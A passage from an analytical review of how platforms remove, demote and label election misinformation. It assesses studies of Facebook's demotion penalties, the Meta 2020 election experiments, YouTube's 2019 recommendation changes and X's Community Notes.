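Of the 80 vaccine pages and groups that disappeared from Facebook in Broniatowski and colleagues' sample, 15 were pro-vaccine. Some of those 15 may have broken other rules, but a policy against anti-vaccine misinformation should not remove many pages that promote vaccination.

Truong and colleagues cite data on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the platform and country. These percentages are not error rates, because platforms forbid many things that are legal and some commenters may have deleted their own comments. Legality is an especially poor test for false claims about elections, many of which are legal. An auditor has to compare each removal with the platform's published rule and, separately, check whether the post was false.

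Successful appeals are not a reliable measure either. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 people appeal and 1,000 of them win, half the appeals succeeded but only 1% of the removals were overturned. The true error rate could be almost anything above 1%, because most people never appeal.

A better way to measure how often a platform removes posts by mistake is for it to keep every post it removes and let an auditor draw a random sample. The auditor would mix these with posts the platform left up and ask fact-checkers from different political backgrounds to judge them all without knowing which had been removed. A sample of 500 removed posts would give the share of mistakes to within about four percentage points.

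Even an accurate system can wrongly remove many posts when most posts are legitimate. Suppose a platform has a million posts about an election, 10,000 of them false, and its removal software has two settings. The cautious setting catches 80% of the false posts and wrongly removes 0.5% of the legitimate ones. The aggressive setting catches 90% and wrongly removes 1%.

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
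| False posts removed | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Legitimate posts removed | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 38% | 52% |

Anyone deciding how strict the software should be needs to know how many more false and legitimate posts a stricter setting would remove. Moving from the cautious setting to the aggressive one removes only 1,000 more false posts, along with another 4,950 legitimate ones. That is about five legitimate posts for every additional false one, whereas the aggressive setting's overall average is about one to one, which some people might accept.

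Counting posts understates the harm of banning an account, because the ban also removes the person's accurate posts and prevents future ones. An auditor could sample posts from each banned account and report what share were false. The timing of a mistake also matters. If a platform wrongly deletes a reminder about polling hours and restores it two days after the vote, its records will show a corrected error even though the reminder is useless by then. No sample of removed posts will include the legitimate posts that people didn't write for fear of losing their accounts.

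Having to act quickly makes these mistakes more likely. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 2020 law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, partly because the deadline left no time for a judge to decide whether a post was illegal. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately delete only the obvious cases and limit the reach of doubtful posts while reviewers examine them. A post that reviewers then find legitimate will have lost some of its audience but will still be online.

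## Demotion: showing posts to fewer people

Facebook gives every post that could appear in someone's feed a relevance score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Demotion lowers a post's score. Anyone who visits the page that published the post will still find it there, but most users stop scrolling before they reach it in their feeds.

A much simplified version of the score is

score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …) × *d*

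where each *p* is the predicted chance that this user will like, share or comment on the post, each *w* is the value the platform puts on that action, and *d* is 1 for an ordinary post and less than 1 for a demoted one.

Suppose a post about rigged voting machines would score 80 for a particular user, and the platform halves that to 40. If 300 other posts score above 40 and the user reads 50 posts a day, the user never sees it. For someone who follows so few pages that they read all 30 new posts each day, demotion changes only the order. It also has little effect on someone who follows mostly unreliable pages, because halving the scores of nearly all the posts in a feed barely changes their order.

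A platform can also demote a whole class of posts by changing the weights used in ranking. An undated internal Facebook post proposes ranking all content without a prediction of how much further sharing a post would set off. Facebook had already dropped this prediction for posts that its software classified as civic or health-related, but the software missed too many civic posts in countries the company considered at risk. The plan was to measure the effect on misinformation and on growth metrics, such as how often people opened the app. So Facebook could measure how a ranking change affected misinformation, at least by its own definition.

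### Why outsiders can rarely see it

A demoted post looks like any other, whereas a deleted video leaves a dead link and a label is visible to anyone who opens the post. YouTube doesn't publish a list of the videos it has stopped recommending, and uploaders have no way of finding out whether theirs are among them.

The date a demotion policy took effect can be just as unclear. In September 2020, Facebook announced that it would reduce the reach of groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions*, worked out when this began by searching for complaints from group administrators. They found 100 posts quoting Facebook's notification. Three dated from June and July 2020, before the announcement, which suggests a trial. Most of the rest came after 23 February 2021. Comparing the weeks before and after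 the announcement would therefore have tested a policy that was barely in force.

Outsiders also seldom have view counts, so they usually count likes, shares and comments instead, which can fall less than views do. If demotion cuts a post's audience from 10,000 people to the group's keenest 4,000, and reactions fall from 200 to 120, views have dropped by 60% but engagement by only 40%. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) offers some evidence that people behave this way, reporting that users in an experiment who saw less content from sources that shared their politics became more likely to engage with what they did see.

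### YouTube's conspiracy videos in 2019

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, but would leave them on the site. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues tested whether people then shared fewer of those videos on Twitter and Reddit. They ran an interrupted time series analysis on about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from 1 October 2018 to 31 May 2019.

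Since they couldn't know which videos YouTube had demoted, they used three groups of likely candidates:

- 6,752 videos that other researchers' software had classified as promoting conspiracy theories, and that YouTube recommended much less often by that spring
- about 85,800 videos from the 80 channels that appeared most often in that list
- 40,764 videos from the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of politically extreme channels whose share of recommendations in one sample had dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% in February 2019

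Videos from 65 mainstream news channels served as the control. The table shows each group's average share of all YouTube links before and after the announcement.

| Videos | Twitter | Reddit | Interrupted time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | 0.182% → 0.144% | 0.148% → 0.087% | Downward trend on both |
| Conspiracy channels | 0.206% → 0.266% | 0.191% → 0.201% | No clear change on Twitter, jump of about 16% on Reddit |
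| Alternative Influence Network | 0.134% → 0.127% | 0.341% → 0.276% | Downward trend on both |
| Mainstream news | 0.210% → 0.307% | 0.441% → 0.526% | Upward trend on both |

Buntain and colleagues take this as evidence that demotion on one platform can reduce sharing on others. That would matter a good deal for elections, because once YouTube stopped recommending a false video, people would also share links to it less on other platforms.

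The fall in conspiracy videos may have another explanation. The list came from YouTube's recommendations, which the other researchers collected from October 2018 to February 2020. A conspiracy video from April 2019 that YouTube never recommended could not get onto the list, however many people shared it. The list would therefore contain more videos from the autumn than from the spring, and people would share the autumn ones less as they aged. This is less of a problem for the channel group, which includes channels' videos whether or not YouTube recommended them, and the researchers found no fall there.

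The timing is also a problem for the politically extreme channels. Their videos stopped being recommended in mid-February, but sharing didn't drop noticeably until mid-May. The researchers suggest that YouTube may have applied its policy to different videos at different times, or begun removing white supremacist videos ahead of a June announcement. However, over 92% of the videos were still online in July. The paper doesn't include the date when the team compiled its list of videos. If they compiled it that May, links to newer videos would be missing from the final weeks and sharing would seem to collapse.

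A week after the announcement, YouTube also removed a feature that let creators tweet their uploads automatically, and links to YouTube fell from 0.88% of tweets before the announcement to 0.58% after it. Buntain and colleagues dealt with this by measuring each group as a share of YouTube links. That works only if all kinds of channels had used the feature equally, so the Twitter results are less reliable than the Reddit results.

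The rise in Reddit links to conspiracy channels may be a side effect of the policy. YouTube did not shorten its list of recommendations, so another video had to replace each demoted one. If the next most similar video came from the same channel and was just mild enough to avoid demotion, the channel could gain viewers. Channels may also have deleted their worst videos or made tamer ones. Mainstream news could have gained from the open slots as well, which would make it a poor control.

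The study counts links rather than views and is not specifically about elections. Its main lesson for an election auditor is to record what replaces the demoted videos. If YouTube replaces recommendations of a video claiming that voting machines switched millions of votes with recommendations of one "just asking questions" about the machines, counting only the first video's recommendations will make the demotion look more successful than it was.

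Buntain and colleagues also argue that demotion avoids a backlash deletion can provoke. When YouTube deleted *Plandemic*, a debunked film about COVID-19, in May 2020, links to the original disappeared within a day or so, but people kept reposting the film on YouTube and sharing it from BitChute for the rest of the month. Buntain and colleagues think this might not have happened if YouTube had stopped recommending the film instead of deleting it. That's a reasonable guess, but it's based on one film, and nobody knows how many more people would have watched the original if it had stayed up.

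### Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders

Facebook demoted sources as well as individual posts. A company employee told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days made an account a "repeat offender", and Facebook could then reduce the reach of everything the account posted. The policy at first applied to pages, groups and websites, and Facebook extended it to individual users in May (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, 2021).

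Vincent and colleagues estimated the penalty's effect on groups and websites. For groups that had published Facebook's notification, they compared the 30 days before the notification with the 30 days after. For the others, they used fact-checkers' records to work out when each source should have been under penalty, and compared those periods with the rest of the time.

| Sources | Number | Median change in engagement per post or article |
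|---|---|---|
| Groups that published the notification | Just over 80 | −16% |
| Groups with two or more false links in 90 days | 138 | −31% |
| Websites with two or more widely shared false articles in 90 days | 275 | −41% |
| Websites with two or more false articles in 90 days, however widely shared | 168 | −47% |

Earlier work by Théro and Vincent found a temporary drop of about 50% for Facebook pages. It found no drop for groups in 2019 and 2020, which fits the later start date. An early version of that work, *Investigating Facebook's policies to tackle misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Théro and Vincent, 2020), reported that only some repeat offenders had periods of reduced popularity, so enforcement seems to have been inconsistent.

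These are decent estimates of a penalty that Facebook never documented properly. They are probably too low because the researchers could see only some of the strikes and must have counted some penalised weeks as normal. But they could also be too high, because fact-checkers tend to pick posts that are spreading widely. A group may therefore get its notification just after a month of unusually high engagement, which would have dropped even without a penalty.

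The totals are less encouraging. Engagement with the penalised groups showed no downward trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites rose until the middle of 2020 and then fell, but it did the same on Twitter, which did not work with fact-checkers. Vincent and colleagues therefore couldn't attribute the long-run fall to Facebook.

A short penalty can reduce engagement while it lasts but barely change the annual total. If a website spends a quarter of the year under a penalty that cuts engagement by 45%, its total for the year falls by about 11%, which ordinary changes in the news could easily hide. A flat total for groups doesn't rule out an effect either, since engagement might have grown without the penalty. But a policy that at best cuts annual engagement by around 11% is modest, and the penalty was also easy to escape. Facebook told group administrators that they could help restore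 their reach by deleting the false post, and a page could clear a strike by adding a correction.

Vincent and colleagues suggest that Facebook should count a deleted post as half a strike and look at more than 90 days of a source's history. The longer period would help in elections, because a page that spread falsehoods during the spring primaries would otherwise have a clean record by November.

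### The emergency changes of November 2020

The most important dispute about demotion concerns an experiment that was not designed to study demotion. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the other participants kept the usual ranked feed.

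People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the ranked feed (equivalently, the ranked feed's share was 40.9% lower), according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Polarisation, political knowledge and other attitudes did not change significantly.

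A chronological feed doesn't score posts, so it doesn't demote them. The experiment therefore compared Facebook's whole ranking system, including demotions, with a feed ordered only by time. It can't show whether ranking by predicted engagement alone raises or lowers the share of untrustworthy content. For example, if engagement ranking raised that share by 50% and demotion then cut it by 61%, the net result would be a fall of about 41%.

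Meta also changed the ranking system during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues examined a separate Meta dataset on views of links to over a thousand news sources in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They found that the untrustworthy share of news views was around 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, and concluded that the measures could account for a considerable part of the 40.9% gap.

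Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so the gap between them was still caused by their different feeds. But "the ranked feed" was Facebook's ordinary system for only the first 40 days. For most or all of the remaining 51, it was an emergency version that Facebook later withdrew. The result is an average of the two, and a reader who takes it as a description of Facebook in a normal month will probably think the ordinary ranking system was better than it was.

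How much better depends on when the measures began and how strong they were. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set to 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59.1. Dividing 59.1 by the fraction of the original share that remained after the measures gives the share that ordinary ranking would have produced.

| Assumption | Untrustworthy share in the ordinary ranked feed, compared with the chronological feed |
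|---|---|
| The measures made no difference | 41% lower |
| They cut the share by 24% from 3 November | 32% lower |
| They cut it by 24% throughout the experiment | 22% lower |

For ordinary ranking to be no better than a chronological feed, the measures would have had to cut the untrustworthy share by about 73% from 3 November onwards. So the criticism probably shrinks the finding without reversing it. (The calculation treats every day as equal and assumes that the measures had no effect on the chronological feed. They may have had some, because people with that feed still saw what their friends had found in ranked feeds and passed on.)

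The 24% figure comes from comparing the share before and after the change, so it has the usual weaknesses of that design. The share would have fallen even without a change to the algorithm if millions of people turned to established news outlets for the results. It would have risen if false claims surged after the vote, in which case the measures reduced it by more than 24%. Guess and colleagues also defined "untrustworthy" by repeated strikes from fact-checkers, whereas Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites.

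A study of web browsing by 1.3 million American desktop users gives some independent support. It found that Facebook's change in November 2020 reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from month to month, according to a summary in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025).

Guess and colleagues partly answered the criticism in their paper by acknowledging that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the alternative. But that caveat is about other systems Facebook could have used, and doesn't indicate that the control group's system changed halfway through. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial about the concerns, but its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors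 Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both the company and its academic partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes the broader complaint that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. This seems the stronger objection, because even if the measures altered no conclusion, readers needed to know about them to judge that for themselves.

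Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but no platform registers changes to its algorithm. The public still doesn't know the dates or effects of most of the 63 measures. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could clean up its feed while researchers were studying it. They don't show that Meta did so, and the election alone was enough reason for the measures. A dated public log of major ranking changes would address this suspicion and help anyone running an interrupted time series.

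### Demoting news in general

Between 2021 and 2024, Meta reduced the visibility of news and political content as a whole. Talaga and colleagues measured the effect using 5.2 million Facebook posts from 40 American news organisations, which had drawn 7.9 billion reactions since 2016. Average reactions to news posts fell by about 78%. Reactions to posts from 21 other pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%.

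They ruled out several other explanations. The news organisations didn't post less, Facebook didn't lose users, there was no similar decline on other platforms, and the number of people visiting some of the outlets' own websites held fairly steady. Low-quality outlets lost the most. After Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, particularly to low-quality outlets.

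That reversal makes the case much more convincing, because few other explanations would account for both the fall and the recovery. The comparison with other pages is good evidence that news in particular lost visibility, but it probably exaggerates how much it lost. If Facebook shows fewer news posts, Walmart and Netflix get some of the space, so part of their 78% rise may come from the same policy. The researchers also list 399 announcements by the company over nine years, about one every eight days, so linking each smaller shift in the data to a particular announcement would be risky.

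Such a broad demotion can also keep users from seeing reliable information about an election. Suppose an average user sees 100 news posts a month, 10 of them from unreliable outlets, and Facebook cuts the reliable posts by 75% and the unreliable ones by 85%. The user now sees 22.5 reliable posts and 1.5 unreliable ones, so the unreliable share has dropped from 10% to about 6%. The policy has worked whether it is judged by exposure to unreliable outlets or by their share of news. But the user has also lost 67.5 reliable posts, some of which might have explained how votes were counted or corrected a rumour about the count.

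An experiment from the 2020 collaboration suggests that this kind of loss matters. When researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, those users saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news and knew less about the news. An auditor should therefore report how much accurate election information a demotion policy hides, just as an audit of removals should count the legitimate posts deleted by mistake.

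### Does seeing fewer falsehoods change what people believe?

In July 2026, the same collaboration published the most direct test so far, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used data on all active American adults on both platforms to measure how much people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They then hid most of those sources from some users' feeds and checked whether those users' beliefs changed.

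The figures in this paragraph come from an article by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who also worked on the half-lives of posts, and were republished by his university, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of the median Facebook user's feed and 0.1% of the median Instagram user's. But 23% of Facebook accounts, about 53 million, received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, who would number nearly six million, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

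The experiment involved nearly 16,000 consenting users and lasted three months around the 2020 election. For half of them, the platforms took posts from untrustworthy sources out of the feed. The posts stayed online, so this was an extreme form of demotion rather than removal. These users' exposure to the sources in their feeds fell by about 70%. The researchers compared the two groups on ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no measurable effect on any outcome, even among users who had previously seen the most from these sources.

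So demotion can greatly reduce exposure, but the reduction did not detectably change the average volunteer's beliefs within three months. Several features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes.

The dose was small. The average Facebook participant lost about three posts a day out of 250. Rizoiu's UTS article also objects that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the control group's feeds. That is true, but it can't matter very much here. If ordinary feeds would have contained 24% fewer untrustworthy posts because of the measures, then without them the participants would have lost about four posts a day instead of three. (In the chronological-feed experiment, the measures had the opposite effect. They made the difference between the groups larger, so they can't explain why attitudes failed to change there.)

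The definition of an untrustworthy source is a more serious limit. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it spreading misinformation twice, and in January 2020 those partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States. Software then applied their verdicts to copies of the same content, labelling about 180 million pieces that year, but it could not label claims that nobody had checked. One estimate found that misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the posts they did flag. If election claims followed a similar pattern, the experiment removed only a small part of the misleading material in people's feeds. It also left in place any false claims that friends had typed out themselves.

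Average effects can hide changes in a small group. If the experiment had 8,000 people in each half and measured belief in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers vary, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.04, which is very small. The threshold would be somewhat higher with the sample split between Facebook and Instagram. But if hiding the posts changed the beliefs of the most exposed 2.5% by 0.2 and nobody else's, the average difference would be 0.005, and the experiment would miss it. Looking at that group separately wouldn't help much, because it would contain about 400 people, enough to detect reliably only a difference of about 0.28 or more.

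This matters for elections because a few thousand people with intense beliefs can threaten officials or storm a building. An experiment designed to answer this question would recruit mainly from the heaviest consumers. But they may be the least willing to join a study run with Meta, and people who volunteer for studies are already unusual. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

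Two other studies are consistent with the null result. In a sister experiment that Iyer describes, researchers demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics. This cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and reduced exposure to misinformation, but had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. That study was observational and looked at general platform use, so it is weaker evidence about misinformation.

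Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on both the 2026 experiment and the study of news visibility, offers an explanation in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media*. She says most people see little political content, and those who come across untrustworthy sources tend to have strong views already and may look for material that supports them. If she's right, demotion mostly hides false claims from people who already believe them. But a three-month experiment on adults during an election can't show whether years of seeing such claims helped form those beliefs.

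A 2026 study of X by Gauthier and colleagues, cited in Clementson (2026), *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, found that the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. The study tested the feed as a whole rather than misinformation, and it covered a different platform and time from the 2020 Facebook experiments. Still, it shows that the null results from Facebook don't hold for every feed.

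Repeating the 2026 experiment on American users would be difficult because it relied on fact-checkers' verdicts to identify the sources, and Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The researchers write that the intervention "is no longer possible" there and that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably".

### Whether demotion changes what people post

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform alone. Clementson argues that they miss an important effect, because people also learn what to post from how posts are ranked. A page with a million followers won't change what it posts when only a few dozen of them are in an experiment. But more people will make claims about stolen ballots if those claims get a large audience. If a platform demotes the claims for everyone, some posters may give up,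 and everybody would then see fewer of them, including on other platforms.

The evidence on posters so far doesn't support this plausible argument very well. In the month after Facebook told groups that it had reduced their reach, the median number of posts fell from 14.4 a day to 11.9, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The share of their links that went to low-credibility sites stayed at 10%. News organisations kept posting at least as often while reactions to their posts fell by 78% over several years. However, posting a link takes a newsroom almost no effort, and someone who makes videos for a living might react very differently to losing most of their audience.

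A platform could test whether demotion reduces how many falsehoods sources post, or only how many people see them, by randomising the penalty among sources instead of users. In a year without a major election, it could take 1,000 pages that qualify as repeat offenders, demote 800 chosen at random, leave the other 200 alone for three months, and compare what the two groups post.

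## Warning labels, community notes and debunking

A label can change whether readers believe a post, how far the post spreads, and whether its author posts falsehoods again. These effects need separate tests because one can occur without the others. For example, an author might delete a labelled post and write a similar one the next day. Researchers can test belief by showing people the same posts with and without labels. Testing spread requires estimating how many people would have shared a labelled post without the label. Testing the effect on authors requires tracking their posts for weeks afterwards.

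### Why labelled posts can spread further

Around the 2020 presidential election, Twitter put warnings on some of Donald Trump's tweets. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) found in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* that the labelled tweets spread further than the unlabelled ones. The labelled tweets might have spread further even without the warnings, so this finding doesn't show that the labels backfired by drawing attention to the tweets.

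The comparison can't show that, because Twitter labelled the most alarming claims, which people were most likely to share anyway. Suppose the labelled tweets would have got 40,000 retweets each without a label, and the label cut this to 30,000. If the other tweets got 20,000 each, the labelled ones spread 50% further even though the labels worked. In general,

observed gap = effect of the label + gap that would have existed anyway

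which here is −10,000 + 20,000 = 10,000. The second term is selection bias.

The early history of community notes shows how large this bias can be. Until 6 October 2022, only a small group of pilot participants could see the notes. The coefficients published in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) imply that, in the three months before that date, misleading tweets with a note rated helpful got about 3.2 times as many retweets as misleading tweets without one. This estimate adjusts for followers, topic and other characteristics. Too few people could see the notes for them to have caused the difference, which arose because contributors were more likely to agree on notes for popular tweets.

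Selection can also make labels look more effective than they are. The review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites a finding that posts labelled "misleading" get 37% fewer retweets than posts deemed "not misleading" as evidence that notes curb misinformation. But that finding compares misleading posts with accurate ones, and measuring the effect of notes requires comparing misleading posts with and without a visible note. Misleading tweets already got fewer retweets than accurate ones during the pilot.

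### Whether readers believe the post

Most of the evidence that labels reduce belief comes from experiments, which assign labels at random to avoid selection bias. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) tested warnings attributed to the platform, fact-checkers, AI or other users. All four reduced trust in false posts, but only the first three significantly reduced people's willingness to share them. The differences between the four sources were not significant, so the study doesn't show that warnings from other users are less effective.

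Labels and notes seem to work better when they explain why a post is misleading. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which community notes made people better at identifying misleading posts. Participants of all political leanings also trusted the notes more than flags with no explanation, such as "Checked by fact-checkers". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found warning labels on Twitter had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, though well-explained labels could reduce interaction.

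These experiments probably overstate a label's effect in an ordinary feed, where many people scroll past it. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that the text of a note on Meta's platforms is smaller than the post's and partly hidden behind a "more" link. To measure a label's effect on belief on a platform, an auditor should therefore randomise the label there and survey everyone who saw the post, including people who never read the label.

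### How X chooses which notes to show

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, describe how Community Notes works. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. Once they have helped five notes reach a verdict, they can write their own. Other contributors then rate each note, and software determines whether the public sees it.

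The software doesn't count votes. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and estimates all of these quantities from the pattern of past ratings. Nobody tells it who is a Republican or a Democrat. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree both like it, their viewpoints can't explain the ratings, so the score rises. In the version that Chuai, Tian and colleagues studied, a note needed at least five ratings and a score of 0.40 for X to display it.

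Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it hard for one party to vote its own notes through, but it also lets either party block an accurate note by rating it unhelpful. This is a particular problem for claims of election fraud, on which the parties disagree most. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026), the journalist Will Oremus describes a "liberal exodus" from X, which he says has become the place where Trump's supporters look for examples of voter fraud. With fewer left-leaning raters, notes on X could take longer to win agreement across viewpoints.

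Contributors can agree on a community note that is wrong, and a note can do harm before they finish rating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken note that led people to accuse MSNBC of manipulation over a video that did show a recent protest. People had shared screenshots of the note while contributors were still rating it.

AI can now also write notes. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. With AI contributors, notes could appear faster and in greater numbers, so the studies below, which use data from 2021 to 2024, may not describe the current system well.

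### The roll-out in 2022

X made notes visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. Chuai, Tian and colleagues used these dates to test whether notes reduced engagement with misleading tweets. They analysed 30,267 English tweets from July 2021 to April 2023, all of which had at least one proposed note, and divided most of them into three groups:

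- 3,387 misleading tweets with a note rated helpful, which the public could see after the roll-out
- 20,669 tweets that contributors had called misleading in notes that never won enough agreement
- 5,602 tweets that were probably accurate, because contributors had marked them "not misleading"

Their difference-in-differences analysis compared how retweets changed in each group after the American roll-out. The last row of the table is calculated from their published coefficients.

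| Comparison | Relative change in retweets (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Misleading with a visible note, against misleading without one | −35.5% (−53.1 to −11.4) |
| Probably accurate, against misleading without a visible note | −39.5% (−59.5 to −9.9) |
| Misleading with a visible note, against probably accurate | −17% (−41 to +17) |

The second row is a placebo test, and it undermines the apparent success of notes in the first. X displayed no notes on the accurate tweets, yet their retweets fell just as much relative to the same comparison group. This is partly because the comparison group, misleading tweets without visible notes, had become more popular over those weeks, so both other groups looked worse beside it.

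Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no evidence of a reduction in engagement. That conclusion is fair, but the study can rule out little, because the interval in the last row runs from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. The worldwide roll-out gives a narrower interval, from an 18% fall to a 29% rise, but American users could already see notes by then, so it measures only the additional effect of showing them to everyone else.

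The study also measured each tweet's total retweets, including those from before the note appeared. After the American roll-out, notes took an average of 2.85 days to appear, by which time most tweets had stopped spreading.

### What happens after a note appears

Later studies followed individual posts over time, so they could separate shares before a note from shares after it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts over up to 12 hours before the note. They then estimated the note's effect as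 the difference between the post and its synthetic control after the note appeared.

| Outcome | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The last row matters most for exposure. Notes nearly halved later reposts of false posts, but those posts lost only about one view in eighteen.

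Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found something similar with a larger dataset and a different method. They matched posts with visible notes to similar posts without them and compared reposts from just before the note appeared with reposts over the following 12 hours. Notes reduced reposts by 62.0%, or 57.8% for political posts. Over the first 36 hours of a post's life, the reduction was only 15.3%. (Their average repost counts, 1,793 with notes and a predicted 2,239 without, imply 20%. The lower figure may be an average of the percentages for individual posts.)

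Both studies passed placebo tests. For instance, when Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour. The main remaining worry is that something else, such as a news story debunking the claim, might happen at the same time as the note. Such a story may both help contributors agree on a note and make readers lose interest in the claim. Slaughter and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting the control posts to those whose notes had come close to being displayed, and their conclusions didn't change.

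Notes also lead users to delete their posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that the public could see the notes above the threshold. The odds of deletion were about twice as high for posts in that group. If 10% of users would delete their posts without a visible note, about 18% would do so with one.

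### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict comes from delay. Like a late removal, a late note can't undo earlier shares, so

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of the spread still to come

For Slaughter and colleagues' reposts, 11.6% is 46.1% of about 25%. The average note therefore arrived when about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. Their results for faster and slower notes show the same thing:

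| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

The notes that take longest to appear may draw attention to old posts. After those notes, posts got 13.6% more views and 27% more replies than expected, although likes and reposts still fell.

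A total reduction of 12% to 15% is well within the roll-out study's wide interval, so the two kinds of study don't contradict each other. Notes substantially reduced sharing once they appeared, but they usually appeared too late to make a difference that the roll-out study could detect.

Notes would reduce reposts much more if they appeared sooner. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimate that notes would have cut total reposts by 53.1% if they had all appeared two hours after the post, but the median delay in their data was 18.1 hours. X has since made its software faster and begun automatically attaching existing notes to posts that reuse the same image or link. These changes should have increased the effect, but an auditor would need new data to confirm it.

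### Whether authors change their behaviour

Losing followers after a note becomes visible on a post might discourage its author from posting more false claims. In *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, Bobek and Pröllochs (2025) tested whether authors do lose followers, using 3,516 posts by 2,142 accounts on X in 2024. They tracked each account's followers from one week before the post to two weeks after it. They could compare accounts that had just received a note with accounts that had not yet received one or never did, because notes appeared on different days.

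One study found no meaningful loss of followers among accounts that received community notes. The sample left out accounts with 500 followers or fewer and accounts with more than ten notes, so it is weak evidence about the most persistent offenders. But those offenders' followers have presumably seen earlier notes and stayed.

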